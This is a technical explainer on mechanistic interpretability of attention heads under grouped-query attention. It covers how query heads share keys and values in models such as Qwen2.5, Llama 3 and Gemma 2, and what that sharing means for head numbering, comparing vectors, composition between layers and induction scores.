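# Interpreting attention heads under grouped-query attention

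## Background: attention heads and shared keys and values

Grouped-query attention (GQA) is a variant of the attention mechanism in transformer language models. In the original design, multi-head attention (MHA), every attention head has its own projections for queries, keys and values. In GQA, several query heads share one key projection and one value projection. The open-weight model families Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 all use GQA. Sharing saves memory with little loss of quality, but it complicates mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour by the computations of its internal parts. Much of that work treats the attention head as the basic unit, and in a GQA model "head" can refer to two different objects.

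### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result back, so the final vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the layers' outputs. A matrix then converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and higher logits mean higher probabilities.

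Attention heads are the parts that move information from one position to another. The description that most interpretability researchers use comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Take one head, indexed h, in a model with ordinary multi-head attention, and write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position i. The head multiplies this vector by three matrices of its own:

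$$q_i^h = W_Q^h x_i, \qquad k_i^h = W_K^h x_i, \qquad v_i^h = W_V^h x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value. A common gloss is that the query describes what a position needs, the key describes what a position has on offer, and the value is the content that other positions can take from it. To decide how much position i should draw on an earlier position j, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at j and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. The result is a score. A softmax then converts the scores for all positions up to i into positive weights that sum to one:

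$$A_{ij}^h = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^h}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Scores of 2, 0 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The weights $A^h$ form the head's attention pattern. The head uses them to average the values, which gives the head output z, and its slice of the output projection carries z back into the residual stream:

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, v_j^h, \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h W_O^h z_i^h$$

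Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, while values and the output projection determine what it copies from those positions. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 also rotate queries and keys by angles that depend on position, and Qwen2.5 adds a bias to the query, key and value projections.

The last sum matters most for interpretability. Programmers usually stack the outputs of all heads and multiply once by a large output matrix, because that runs faster. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own block of the matrix and adding the results. The heads of a layer therefore work in parallel and contribute separate terms, so a researcher can delete one term without changing the others. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads as both additive and independent. Under GQA the heads are still additive, but their independence is less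 straightforward because two heads can now depend on the same key and value matrices.

### Sharing keys and values

A grouped-query layer has fewer key-value heads (KV heads) than query heads. The number of query heads per KV head is the group size, r. Counting from zero, query head h belongs to group g = floor(h/r), and it computes

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i^h \cdot k_j^{g}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right) v_j^{g}, \qquad g = \lfloor h/r \rfloor$$

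Only the superscripts on k and v have changed. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and 2 KV heads in each layer, so r is 6. Query heads 0 to 5 read from KV head 0, and query heads 6 to 11 read from KV head 1. Each query head still has its own query, so it can form its own attention pattern.

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. The keys and values of those earlier tokens do not change, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reads them back at every step. It doesn't need to store old queries, because each query is used only at the position that produced it. Designers who want a smaller cache therefore reduce the number of keys and values and leave the queries alone.

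The machine-learning writer Raschka calculates the cache memory per token and layer as two (one key and one value) times the number of KV heads, times the head dimension, times the bytes per number. A configuration file for Qwen2.5-1.5B on Hugging Face lists a hidden size of 1,536 and 12 heads, which gives a head dimension of 128. With the model's 2 KV heads and two bytes per number, one layer needs 1,024 bytes per token, and all 28 layers need 28 KiB. With 12 KV heads, the same model would need 168 KiB per token. For a single sequence of 32,768 tokens, the cache takes 0.875 GiB with 2 KV heads and would take 5.25 GiB with 12. Reading the cache at each step also takes time, and this memory traffic often limits generation speed more than the arithmetic does.

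Noam Shazeer proposed an earlier way to make this saving in 2019, multi-query attention (MQA), in which all the query heads of a layer share a single KV head. MQA shrinks the cache as far as sharing within a layer can, but it can hurt quality and destabilise training. In *GQA* (2023), Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues trained several models with MQA from scratch and saw frequent spikes in the loss. The finished models diverged as soon as they were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs. They proposed dividing the query heads into G groups with one KV head each, which is the same as MQA when G is one and the same as MHA when G equals the number of query heads.

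They compared MHA and MQA with GQA, which falls between them, on T5 XXL, a large encoder-decoder model from Google. Scores were averaged over seven summarisation, translation and question-answering datasets. MHA scored 47.2 and took 1.51 seconds per sample, while MQA scored 46.6 and took 0.24 seconds. GQA with eight groups scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, so it was nearly as fast as MQA and scored 0.1 points below MHA.

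Ainslie and colleagues did not train these grouped models from the beginning. They converted an existing MHA checkpoint. For each group they averaged the key matrices of its original heads into one matrix, and did the same with the value matrices:

$$W_K^{g} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{h \in g} W_K^h, \qquad W_V^{g} = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{h \in g} W_V^h$$

They then continued pre-training for 5% of the original number of steps so that the model could adapt. When a smaller T5 was converted to MQA, averaging the heads' matrices worked better than keeping the first head's, and both worked better than starting the shared matrices at random. The grouped XXL model performed reasonably well straight after conversion, whereas the MQA version was of little use until it was trained further. Other researchers have since looked for better ways to convert MHA models than a plain average.

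For someone studying a model's internals, it matters whether the model was converted to GQA or trained with it from the start. The heads in a converted group once had separate keys and values and may have learned separate jobs with them, while heads trained with GQA from the start have always shared theirs. Most current models were trained with GQA from the start. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026) describes the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families as trained with GQA, and the developers of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 present it as part of the architecture they pre-trained. Ainslie and colleagues had no model trained from scratch to compare with, and they evaluated only encoder-decoder models. The developers of Gemma 2 later compared two versions of their decoder-only 9B model on four benchmarks, where the MHA version averaged 50.3 and the GQA version 50.8. Newer designs compete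 with GQA, notably multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cached state, but Raschka still counts plain GQA among the choices in new open models of 2026.

### Head counts in five models

| Model | Layers | Query heads per layer | KV heads per layer | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24 | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 8 | 4 |
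| Gemma 2 2B | 26 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

These figures come from the developers' reports: the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and *Gemma 2* (2024). The Llama and Gemma figures match the architecture table Wessel prepared for her experiments in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026).

Head counts in secondary tables are worth checking because these tables contain errors. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists Llama 3.1 8B, a GQA model, as MHA and gives Qwen2.5-7B 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, where Qwen's model card has 28 and 4. Such mistakes can undermine a result. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) compares Llama-3.2-1B with Qwen2.5-1.5B as an approximate test of MHA against GQA. But Llama-3.2-1B also uses GQA, with 32 query heads and 8 KV heads, as *Global Ranks Survive, Selected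 Heads Shift* (2026) correctly records, so the comparison is between group sizes of 4 and 6.

The term "groups" also has two meanings. The Gemma 2 developers describe their setting as "num_groups = 2", where 2 is the number of query heads per KV head in all three of their models. As Ainslie and colleagues use the term, Gemma 2 2B has four groups of two query heads each.

### The standard test and the usual tools

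Researchers developed most of the tools for studying heads on MHA models, especially GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. The best-known study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), examined how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification. In this task, the model completes a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. For example, *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) uses the prompt "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". A model can solve the task by collecting the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. The task is convenient for experiments because the answer is a single token and the names are easy to swap. It has become the standard test, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still relies on it.

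Researchers usually score the task by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. A positive value means that the model gives the correct name a higher probability. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, a difference of 1 makes the correct name about 2.7 times as probable as the other. Wang and colleagues measured a mean difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small.

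A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. Wang and colleagues described a circuit for this task with 26 heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has already occurred, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads at the end attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero or an average to see what the model loses without it. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, probably because later parts of a model rely on the usual level of an activation, so they used averages over similar sentences with unrelated names. Ablation can also understate a head's importance. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, other heads that had been doing little took over the copying.

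Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on a different prompt. A researcher might run the model on the Mary and John sentence, swap in one head's output from a sentence about other people, and measure how much the logit difference falls. A large fall suggests that the head carried information about the names.

Attribution assigns each component or connection a share of the model's output. Measuring these shares exactly would require a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate them with gradients, which indicate how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly.

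An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two properties on repeated sequences of random tokens: the head attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated, and its output raises that token's logit. The first property concerns the attention pattern, and thus queries and keys, while the second concerns values and the output projection. In a grouped model, each property depends partly on one query head's own matrices and partly on matrices shared by the whole group.

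### Which object is "head 7"?

In GPT-2 small, a layer number and a head number fully identify a head. "Head 9.9", one of the name movers, refers to one set of query, key, value and output matrices that nothing else in the layer uses. Researchers have used the same notation for grouped models, with differing results.

Most of these papers count query heads. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) counts 32 heads per layer in Llama-3-8B and scores each one for induction. TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, encourages this way of counting because, as Wessel notes, it makes a separate copy of the key and value matrices for every query head so that numbering works the same way in every model. Someone who inspects a layer of Llama 3.1 8B with these copies in place will find 32 key matrices, of which only 8 are distinct.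 *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) repeats the shared weights of Qwen2-0.5B by hand so that it can analyse the model as if it had MHA.

Other papers count KV heads. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025), which fine-tunes chosen heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, identifies them by KV index, so its heads are numbered 0 to 3 in a layer with 28 query heads. *Weight Patching* (2026), which intervenes on model weights, had to slice the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B differently from those of Llama-2-13B, where every head has its own keys and values.

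A single study sometimes uses both conventions. Venkatesh's table lists head 6 of layer 0 as the most important head for factual recall in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while his text attributes the effect to ablating KV head 1. The labels are compatible because query head 6 reads from KV head 1, but ablating query head 6 silences only that head, whereas ablating KV head 1 disturbs all six query heads that read from it.

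In Llama 3.1 8B, query head 7 reads from KV head 1, while KV head 7 serves query heads 28 to 31. If a researcher reports that "head 7" of some layer performs a task, the label could therefore mean either query head 7 or KV head 7.

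## What heads in a group share and what they keep

The effects of sharing keys and values are easier to see when we multiply a head's query matrix with its key matrix, and its value matrix with the head's slice of the output projection. Elhage and colleagues introduced this step for MHA, and it also works for GQA if the key and value matrices are indexed by group instead of by head.

### The QK and OV maps under sharing

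In their survey of interpretability methods, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write residual vectors as rows, so that the matrices appear in the order in which the model applies them. The query at position i is then $x_i W_Q^h$, and each matrix is the transpose of its counterpart in column notation. For query head h in group g, the two products are

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^h (W_K^g)^\top, \qquad W_{OV}^h = W_V^g W_O^h$$

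The first is the QK map, which determines the scores. The second is the OV map, which determines what the head adds to the residual stream once its attention pattern is fixed:

$$s_{ij}^h = \frac{x_i\, W_{QK}^h\, x_j^\top}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad o_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h\, x_j\, W_{OV}^h$$

Here i is the destination position, which attends to the source position j. The formulas leave out biases, rotary embeddings and the normalisation that models apply to x before each layer.

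In Qwen2.5-1.5B, $W_Q^h$, $W_K^g$ and $W_V^g$ each have 1,536 rows and 128 columns, and $W_O^h$ has 128 rows and 1,536 columns. Each head's QK and OV maps are therefore 1,536 by 1,536 matrices of rank at most 128. The 12 QK maps in a layer share 2 key matrices, and the 12 OV maps share 2 value matrices.

Each query head multiplies its group's shared values by its own slice of the output projection, so a layer of Llama 3 8B has 32 OV maps, one per query head. McCormick's *Patterns and Messages* describes such a layer as having 32 "pattern heads" and 8 "message heads", and the outputs of a group as different compositions of the same messages. This describes the values well, but if a message means what reaches the residual stream, the layer has 32 message heads rather than 8.

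The shared factor limits what a group can read from a source position. If the residual vector at position j changes in a direction u for which $u W_K^g = 0$, the key at j stays the same, and so do the scores that all six query heads give to that position. The key depends only on the residual vector's component in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, and the value depends only on its component in another such subspace. All the heads in a group share these two subspaces.

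Within those limits, the heads can still behave very differently. If a group's key subspace encodes whether a token is a name and whether it starts a sentence, one query head can attend to names while another attends to sentence openings. But if grammatical number lies outside that subspace, no head in the group can single out plural nouns. Each head's query matrix $W_Q^h$ determines which features of the destination matter and how they match the keys, and $W_O^h$ determines where in the residual stream the result goes.

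With the residual vectors of all positions stacked into a matrix X, the output of the whole group is

$$\sum_{h \in g} A^h \,(X W_V^g)\, W_O^h$$

The bracketed values are the same in every term. Heads in a group share the copied keys and values, but their outputs differ whenever their attention patterns differ, as the formula for GQA in *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) implies. The paper also remarks in passing that the output is identical for all heads within a group, which is true only of the copied keys and values.

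The remark does hold in one special case. If all six heads of a group put their full weight on the same token j, each head output z equals $v_j$, and the group writes $v_j \sum_h W_O^h$. A single head with the summed output matrix would write the same thing. On that input the six heads carry at most 128 dimensions of information about token j, whereas six MHA heads attending to the same token could carry up to 768. The heads of a group have to attend to different tokens to bring more than one value vector's worth of information to a destination.

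Rotary embeddings rotate the query according to its own position and the key according to the source position before the score is computed (*GaugeQuant*, 2026). The score depends on the two positions only through the offset between them, so a head has a separate QK map for each offset, $W_Q^h R_{i-j} (W_K^g)^\top$, where $R_{i-j}$ is the combined rotation. This rotation acts on the 128 numbers left after projection, so it doesn't change which residual directions the keys can read.

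The heads in a Qwen2.5 group also share a key bias and a value bias, which have different effects. A head's attention weights sum to one, so the value bias $b_V^g$ adds the same vector, $b_V^g W_O^h$, to the head's output wherever it attends. In a model without rotary embeddings, a key bias adds the same amount to every score for a given query, and the softmax cancels it. With rotary embeddings, the amount depends on the distance between the tokens, so a shared key bias can give each head its own preference for near or distant tokens, depending on its query.

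### A worked example with two heads

In a small example, a group has two query heads with two-dimensional keys and values, and the context has two tokens, A and B. Both heads share the same keys and values. A's key and value are both (1,0), and B's are both (0,1). At the current position, head 0 has the query (3,0) and head 1 has the query (0,3).

Without scaling, head 0 scores A at 3 and B at 0, which the softmax turns into weights of $e^3/(e^3+1) \approx 0.953$ and 0.047. Head 1's scores are reversed, so each head puts about 95% of its weight on a different token, although the two heads share every key and value. Dividing the scores by the usual $\sqrt{2}$ would reduce the larger weight to about 89%.

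The head outputs are (0.953, 0.047) and (0.047, 0.953). The output slices determine what later layers can recover from them. If both heads used the same slice, say the identity matrix, their sum would be (1, 1). Two heads that each split their attention equally between A and B would also produce (1, 1), so the two cases would be indistinguishable in the residual stream. If head 0 instead writes to the first two dimensions of a four-dimensional stream and head 1 to the last two, the result is (0.953, 0.047, 0.047, 0.953), and later layers can tell which head attended to which token.

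### How much of the residual stream a layer can read

Each KV head of Qwen2.5-1.5B reads at most 128 dimensions of the residual stream for its keys. With two KV heads, a layer reads at most 2 × 128 = 256 of the 1,536 dimensions for its keys and at most 256 for its values. An MHA layer with 12 heads of the same size could read all 1,536 for each.

"Dimensions" here means directions in the residual stream, not entries of the vector. Even if the key and value subspaces do not overlap, together they cover only 512 dimensions, so at least 1,024 dimensions of a source token's vector have no influence on what this layer's attention moves from that token.

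The limit applies only to source positions. At the destination, the 12 query matrices can together read 12 × 128 = 1,536 dimensions, and the 12 output slices can write to all 1,536. A GQA layer can therefore use the full state of the current token to form its queries, but it reads only a narrow projection of each token in the context.

When the number of query heads times the head dimension equals the size of the residual stream, a layer's keys can read at most 1/r of the stream's dimensions, where r is the group size. A group size of six therefore gives one sixth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 8 KV heads read at most 1,024 of 4,096 dimensions, or a quarter. In Qwen2.5-7B, the 4 KV heads read at most 512 of 3,584, or a seventh. Meng and colleagues reach the same bound by copying the key matrix once per query head. The copied matrix is larger, but its rank cannot exceed the number of KV heads times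 the head dimension.

In probing, researchers train a small classifier to detect a feature in the residual stream. A successful probe shows that the information is present at a position, but not that the next attention layer can use it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a random direction keeps on average at most one sixth of its squared length when projected onto the subspace that the keys read. Before claiming that a layer attends to a feature, it is worth multiplying the feature's direction by $W_K^g$ for each KV head to check how much of it remains.

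These figures and the MHA figures are upper limits, because MHA heads may read overlapping subspaces and a layer may not use every dimension it can read. Elhage and colleagues point out that information written to a subspace of the residual stream stays there until some layer removes it, so a later layer may read what one layer cannot. Together, the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B have 28 × 256 = 7,168 key dimensions, enough to cover the residual stream several times over. The feed-forward layers can also rewrite information into directions that a later group reads.

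Sharing imposes two limits. A layer of Qwen2.5-7B can read only 512 dimensions for its keys, and each query head can use only the 128 that belong to its group. Meng and colleagues removed only the second limit by converting the model to multi-head latent attention, in which all 28 query heads use the same 512 numbers but each has its own projection from 512 to 128. They then fine-tuned the original and the converted model on instruction data, updating only the key and value weights. The converted model reached a lower training loss and scored higher, particularly on mathematics and code.

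This suggests that the heads benefited somewhat from having their own keys, but the evidence is weak. The conversion also added about 0.1 billion parameters. When Meng and colleagues initialised the added matrices with an identity map instead of an orthogonal decomposition, the model scored 82.11% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 81.96% for the original. The benefit therefore seems to depend heavily on how the new matrices are initialised.

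### Which vectors can be compared

The individual numbers in a key have no fixed meaning, because the model uses keys only through their dot products with queries. In an MHA model without rotary embeddings, one can take any invertible 128 by 128 matrix Λ and make the replacement

$$W_Q^h \to W_Q^h \Lambda, \qquad W_K^h \to W_K^h \Lambda^{-\top}$$

The QK map stays the same, since $W_Q^h \Lambda \Lambda^{-1} (W_K^h)^\top = W_Q^h (W_K^h)^\top$. So all scores and predictions stay the same too, although all of that head's queries and keys have changed. In a model with biases, the biases have to change along with the weights, as Kim (2026) notes in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Mathematicians call this kind of freedom a gauge symmetry.

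In MHA, each head can have its own Λ. Changing the coordinates of head 4 alone can greatly change the cosine similarity between a query of head 3 and a query of head 4. The model still computes the same thing, so we can't use the similarity to learn anything about what it computes.

In GQA, changing the shared key matrix alters the keys for the whole group, so every query matrix in the group has to be adjusted by the same Λ to compensate. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) proves this for rotations, where sharing the keys leaves one free rotation per group instead of one per query head, and uses the result for an optimiser. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) uses the same constraint to align the weights of two GQA models, fitting a single rotation to each key head and all the query heads that read from it. Kim notes that the constraint also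 applies to rescaling, which can distort gradient-based rankings of whole groups.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the queries of heads 0 to 5 are all expressed in the coordinates of KV head 0. If we subtract head 5's query from head 0's at the same position, the dot product of the result with any of that KV head's keys equals the difference between the two heads' unscaled scores for that token. The same subtraction for heads 5 and 6 has no such meaning, because head 6 belongs to the other group, whose coordinates can change independently.

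Rotary embeddings restrict the allowed changes further. They divide the 128 dimensions of a query or key into 64 planes and rotate each plane at its own rate as the position advances. A change of coordinates preserves the scores at every distance only if it commutes with all these rotations. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that when the 64 rates differ, the only allowed changes rotate each plane by some angle and scale it by some positive factor. This leaves 128 adjustable numbers per KV head, compared with 16,384 for an arbitrary matrix. An arbitrary rotation of the whole key space therefore preserves the scores exactly only in a model without rotary embeddings.

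Even within a group, cosine similarity between queries is still unreliable, because rescaling queries and keys can change it without changing any attention score. For example, the queries (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), which each span two rotary planes, have a cosine similarity of zero. Doubling the first plane of every query in the group and halving the first plane of every key leaves all scores the same, but the queries become (2, 0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, −1, 0), with a cosine similarity of (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. Yao and colleagues show that key norms and the principal directions of a set of keys have the same problem. They don't discuss GQA, but their proof applies to each KV head and the queries that read from it.

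"Directly comparable" thus has a limited meaning. Within a group, it makes sense to ask whether two queries are equal, whether one is a multiple of another, or how their difference affects the score of a given key. It does not make sense to ask for the angle between them without choosing a scale for each plane. Yao and colleagues offer a way around this for keys: measure how much the attention scores would change, on average over actual queries, if one key replaced another. The same idea works for two queries in a group:

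$$D^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big((q^h - q^{h'}) \cdot (k_j - \bar{k})\big)^2$$

Here $\bar{k}$ is the average of the n keys in the context, and all vectors are post-rotation. Subtracting the average removes any difference that shifts all of a head's scores equally, since such a shift doesn't change the softmax output. In the two-head example, D is 3. A coordinate change that preserves the scores leaves D unchanged.

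Values have no comparable restriction, because the model never rotates them by position. As *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) sets out, one can apply any invertible matrix Γ to the shared values as long as every query head in the group compensates in its output slice:

$$W_V^g \to W_V^g \Gamma, \qquad W_O^h \to \Gamma^{-1} W_O^h \quad \text{for every } h \text{ in } g$$

In exact arithmetic the outputs do not change, though rounding the new weights to the stored precision can introduce small differences. Head outputs z within a group therefore also share coordinates. Passing the z of head 0 through the output slice of head 5 gives what head 5 would have written with head 0's attention pattern. Head 6 is in a different group, so passing its z through that slice would not give a meaningful result.

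Comparisons across groups or between layers have to use quantities that do not depend on these coordinates, such as attention patterns, full QK and OV maps, output vectors in the residual stream, and the subspaces that a matrix reads from or writes to. Yao and colleagues cite the projection kernel as a sound measure because it compares subspaces of the residual stream rather than vectors inside a head.

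### How earlier heads affect a group

Heads in different layers interact through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, depending on whether the output of an earlier head enters the query, the key or the value of a later one. For an earlier head a and a later query head h in group g, the matrices that carry the signal are

$$W_O^a W_Q^h \ \text{(Q-composition)}, \qquad W_O^a W_K^g \ \text{(K-composition)}, \qquad W_O^a W_V^g \ \text{(V-composition)}$$

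Each query head in a group has its own query matrix $W_Q^h$, but all the heads in the group share one key matrix and one value matrix. An earlier head can therefore alter one head's query alone by writing in a direction that only $W_Q^h$ reads, whereas any change it makes to a key or value reaches every head in the group. An earlier head has 36 separate connections to a later MHA layer with 12 heads, one to each head's query, key and value. If the later layer instead has two KV heads, there are 16 connections, of which 12 are to queries, 2 to keys and 2 to values.

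A change that reaches every head need not affect every head. The two-head example shows the possibilities.

| Change | Head 0's weights on A and B | Head 1's weights on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| Head 0's query becomes (0,3) | 0.05, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.95 |
| A's key becomes (0,1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| A's key becomes (1,1) | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.50 |

The new query changes head 0's attention but not head 1's. Changing A's key to (0,1) affects both heads. Changing it to (1,1) affects only head 1, even though both heads use the new key, because head 0's query is zero in the direction of the added component.

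A trained model could use the same arrangement to send separate signals through a shared key. If the six query heads of a group in Qwen2.5-1.5B responded to separate parts of the key space, each would have about 21 of the 128 dimensions to itself. Sharing a key therefore leaves less room for separate signals but does not rule them out. The weights alone are not enough to determine how similarly the heads of a group behave in practice, so this has to be measured.

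A change to a shared value also affects each head differently, in proportion to the head's attention weight on that token. If the value of A doubles to (2,0), both attention patterns stay the same, but the first component of the output rises by 0.95 for head 0 and by 0.05 for head 1. Each head's output slice can then pass the change on or discard it.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that two heads linked by V-composition act much like a single "virtual" head, which moves information from one position to a second and then to a third. Its OV map is the product of the two heads' OV maps. Under GQA, one earlier head forms six virtual heads with a group. Their OV maps share the factor $W_V^a W_O^a W_V^g$ and differ only in the final output slice, so all six carry the same content, but they can deliver it to different positions and write it in different directions.

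Induction heads typically depend on K-composition. An earlier head copies information about each token's predecessor into that token's residual vector, and the induction head compares the current token with this copied information. In a grouped model, the copied information enters the shared key, so all six query heads in a Qwen2.5-1.5B group can use it. Whether a head uses it for induction still depends on its own query and output slices.

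## Reading attention patterns when heads share keys

Sharing keys does not reduce the number of attention patterns, because each query head keeps its own queries. For any prompt, Qwen2.5-1.5B produces 336 patterns (28 layers × 12 query heads) from 56 KV heads, and a plot of any one can be read the same way as a plot from GPT-2.

GQA reduces the number of keys and values in each layer, and *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) counts this as an advantage because it makes heads easier to analyse. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models in the study, has 4 sets of keys and values per layer instead of 28. This makes the keys and values easier to analyse, but each layer still has 28 attention patterns, and sharing keys makes it harder to tell why two of them look alike.

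### The induction score

Scores that researchers compute from a single pattern also remain well defined. The best known is the induction score, which measures how closely a head's pattern matches that of an induction head. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give the model a sequence of N tokens followed by the same sequence again, and compute for each head

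$$I^h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=N+1}^{2N-1} A^h_{i,\,i-N+1}$$

With the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, N is 5. The sum includes the attention weights from the second A to the first B, from the second B to the first C, and so on, ending with the weight from the second D to the first E. It omits the second E because nothing follows E in the first copy. A head that always attends fully to the right token scores 1. With N = 1,000, as in their experiments, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.0007.

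The tokens should be random because in ordinary text, grammar or meaning can also lead a head to attend to the right token. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova sampled 50 random tokens, excluding the most and least common 4%, repeated them four times, and averaged the scores over five sequences. With four copies, there can be up to three correct tokens to attend to. A score should add up the attention on all of them, or a head that divides its attention among them will look weaker than it is.

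Published values are hard to compare. In Llama-3-8B, Crosbie and Shutova found that about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. If the other 97% scored below 0.3, the mean over all heads was at most about 0.32. But Bajaj and colleagues report a mean of 0.34 for the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.26 for Qwen2.5-7B. A mean of 0.34 would imply that the average head places a third of its attention on one token among more than a thousand. The prompts differed, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the gap. Ranking heads within one's own measurement is safer than adopting a threshold from another paper.

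The score also measures only the attention pattern, which is the first half of the definition of an induction head, so Crosbie and Shutova describe a high score as a proxy. If two heads in a group both score 0.9, one may raise the logit of the copied token while the other, through its own output slice, writes something that only a later layer uses. Telling them apart requires measuring what each head adds to the residual stream and how that changes the logits.

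### Why patterns in a group differ or agree

For one query head, the ratio between the weights on two tokens j and m depends only on the query and the difference between the two keys:

$$\log\frac{A^h_{ij}}{A^h_{im}} = \frac{q_i^h \cdot (k_j^g - k_m^g)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

For another head in the same group, only $q_i^h$ changes, so all differences between the heads' patterns come from the queries, as in the earlier example of two heads that attend to opposite tokens. In MHA, two heads with the same queries can still have different patterns because their keys differ.

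Resemblances are harder to interpret. Let $\bar q_i$ be the average query of the group at position i, and $\delta_i^h$ the amount by which head h departs from it. Each unscaled score then has two parts:

$$q_i^h \cdot k_j^g = \bar q_i \cdot k_j^g + \delta_i^h \cdot k_j^g$$

The first part is the same for every head in the group. If one key has a very large dot product with the average query, all six heads of a Qwen2.5-1.5B group can attend mostly to that token, however different their $\delta_i^h$ are.

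Many heads often attend to the first token of a prompt regardless of its content, so researchers call it an attention sink. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (Basavaraj and Kumar, 2026) reports that in GPT-2, for queries from the ninth token onward, the first token received 0.403 of the attention on average, compared with 0.003 for each of the next three tokens. GPT-2 uses multi-head attention (MHA), in which each head has its own keys, so sinks do not depend on shared keys. Sinks can make heads look alike even when they are in different groups, and a large sink can hide real similarities and differences between heads.

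Figures from *Sentinel* (2025), which uses attention patterns to decide which parts of a prompt to keep, show how misleading this can be. The table gives the average attention of three heads in layer 3 of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. "Supporting" sentences contain the facts needed for the answer. Each KV head serves seven query heads, so heads 0 and 5 are in the same group and head 10 is in the other.

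| Query head | KV head | Sink tokens | Supporting | Question | Other context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The sink alone can change whether a head looks more similar to one in its own group or to one in another. If we treat each row as a vector of four numbers, heads 0 and 5, which share a group, have a cosine similarity of 0.96, while heads 0 and 10, which don't, have only 0.33. Without the sink column, the similarity of heads 0 and 5 falls to 0.33 and that of heads 0 and 10 rises to 0.99. This is because, away from the sink, heads 0 and 10 attend mainly to the question, whereas head 5 attends mainly to the rest of the context. We can't infer how groups behave in general from three selected heads and such coarse categories.

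### What researchers have measured

*Beyond Uniform Query Distribution* (Khan, Khaquan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early result on similarity within groups, from vision transformers. The models were converted from MHA to GQA by averaging keys and values, mostly with two query heads per group, and then trained for one more pass over ImageNet. In the MHA models, no head's output was especially similar to another's. After conversion, heads in the same group had very similar outputs. Khan and colleagues show this in heat maps without giving similarity values, and they suspect that it contributes to the converted models' lower accuracy. To reduce the similarity, they subtracted random noise from each group's attention output. The similarity fell, but so did accuracy, on all four datasets and for all three model sizes. The noise itself may have lowered accuracy, so this experiment doesn't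 settle whether the similarity was harmful.

The finding is weak evidence about attention patterns. The heads in a group average the same value vectors, so their outputs z tend to be similar even when their patterns differ somewhat. Value vectors in different groups have unrelated coordinates, so two heads from different groups can have different outputs even when their patterns are the same. Comparing z is therefore biased towards finding similarity within groups.

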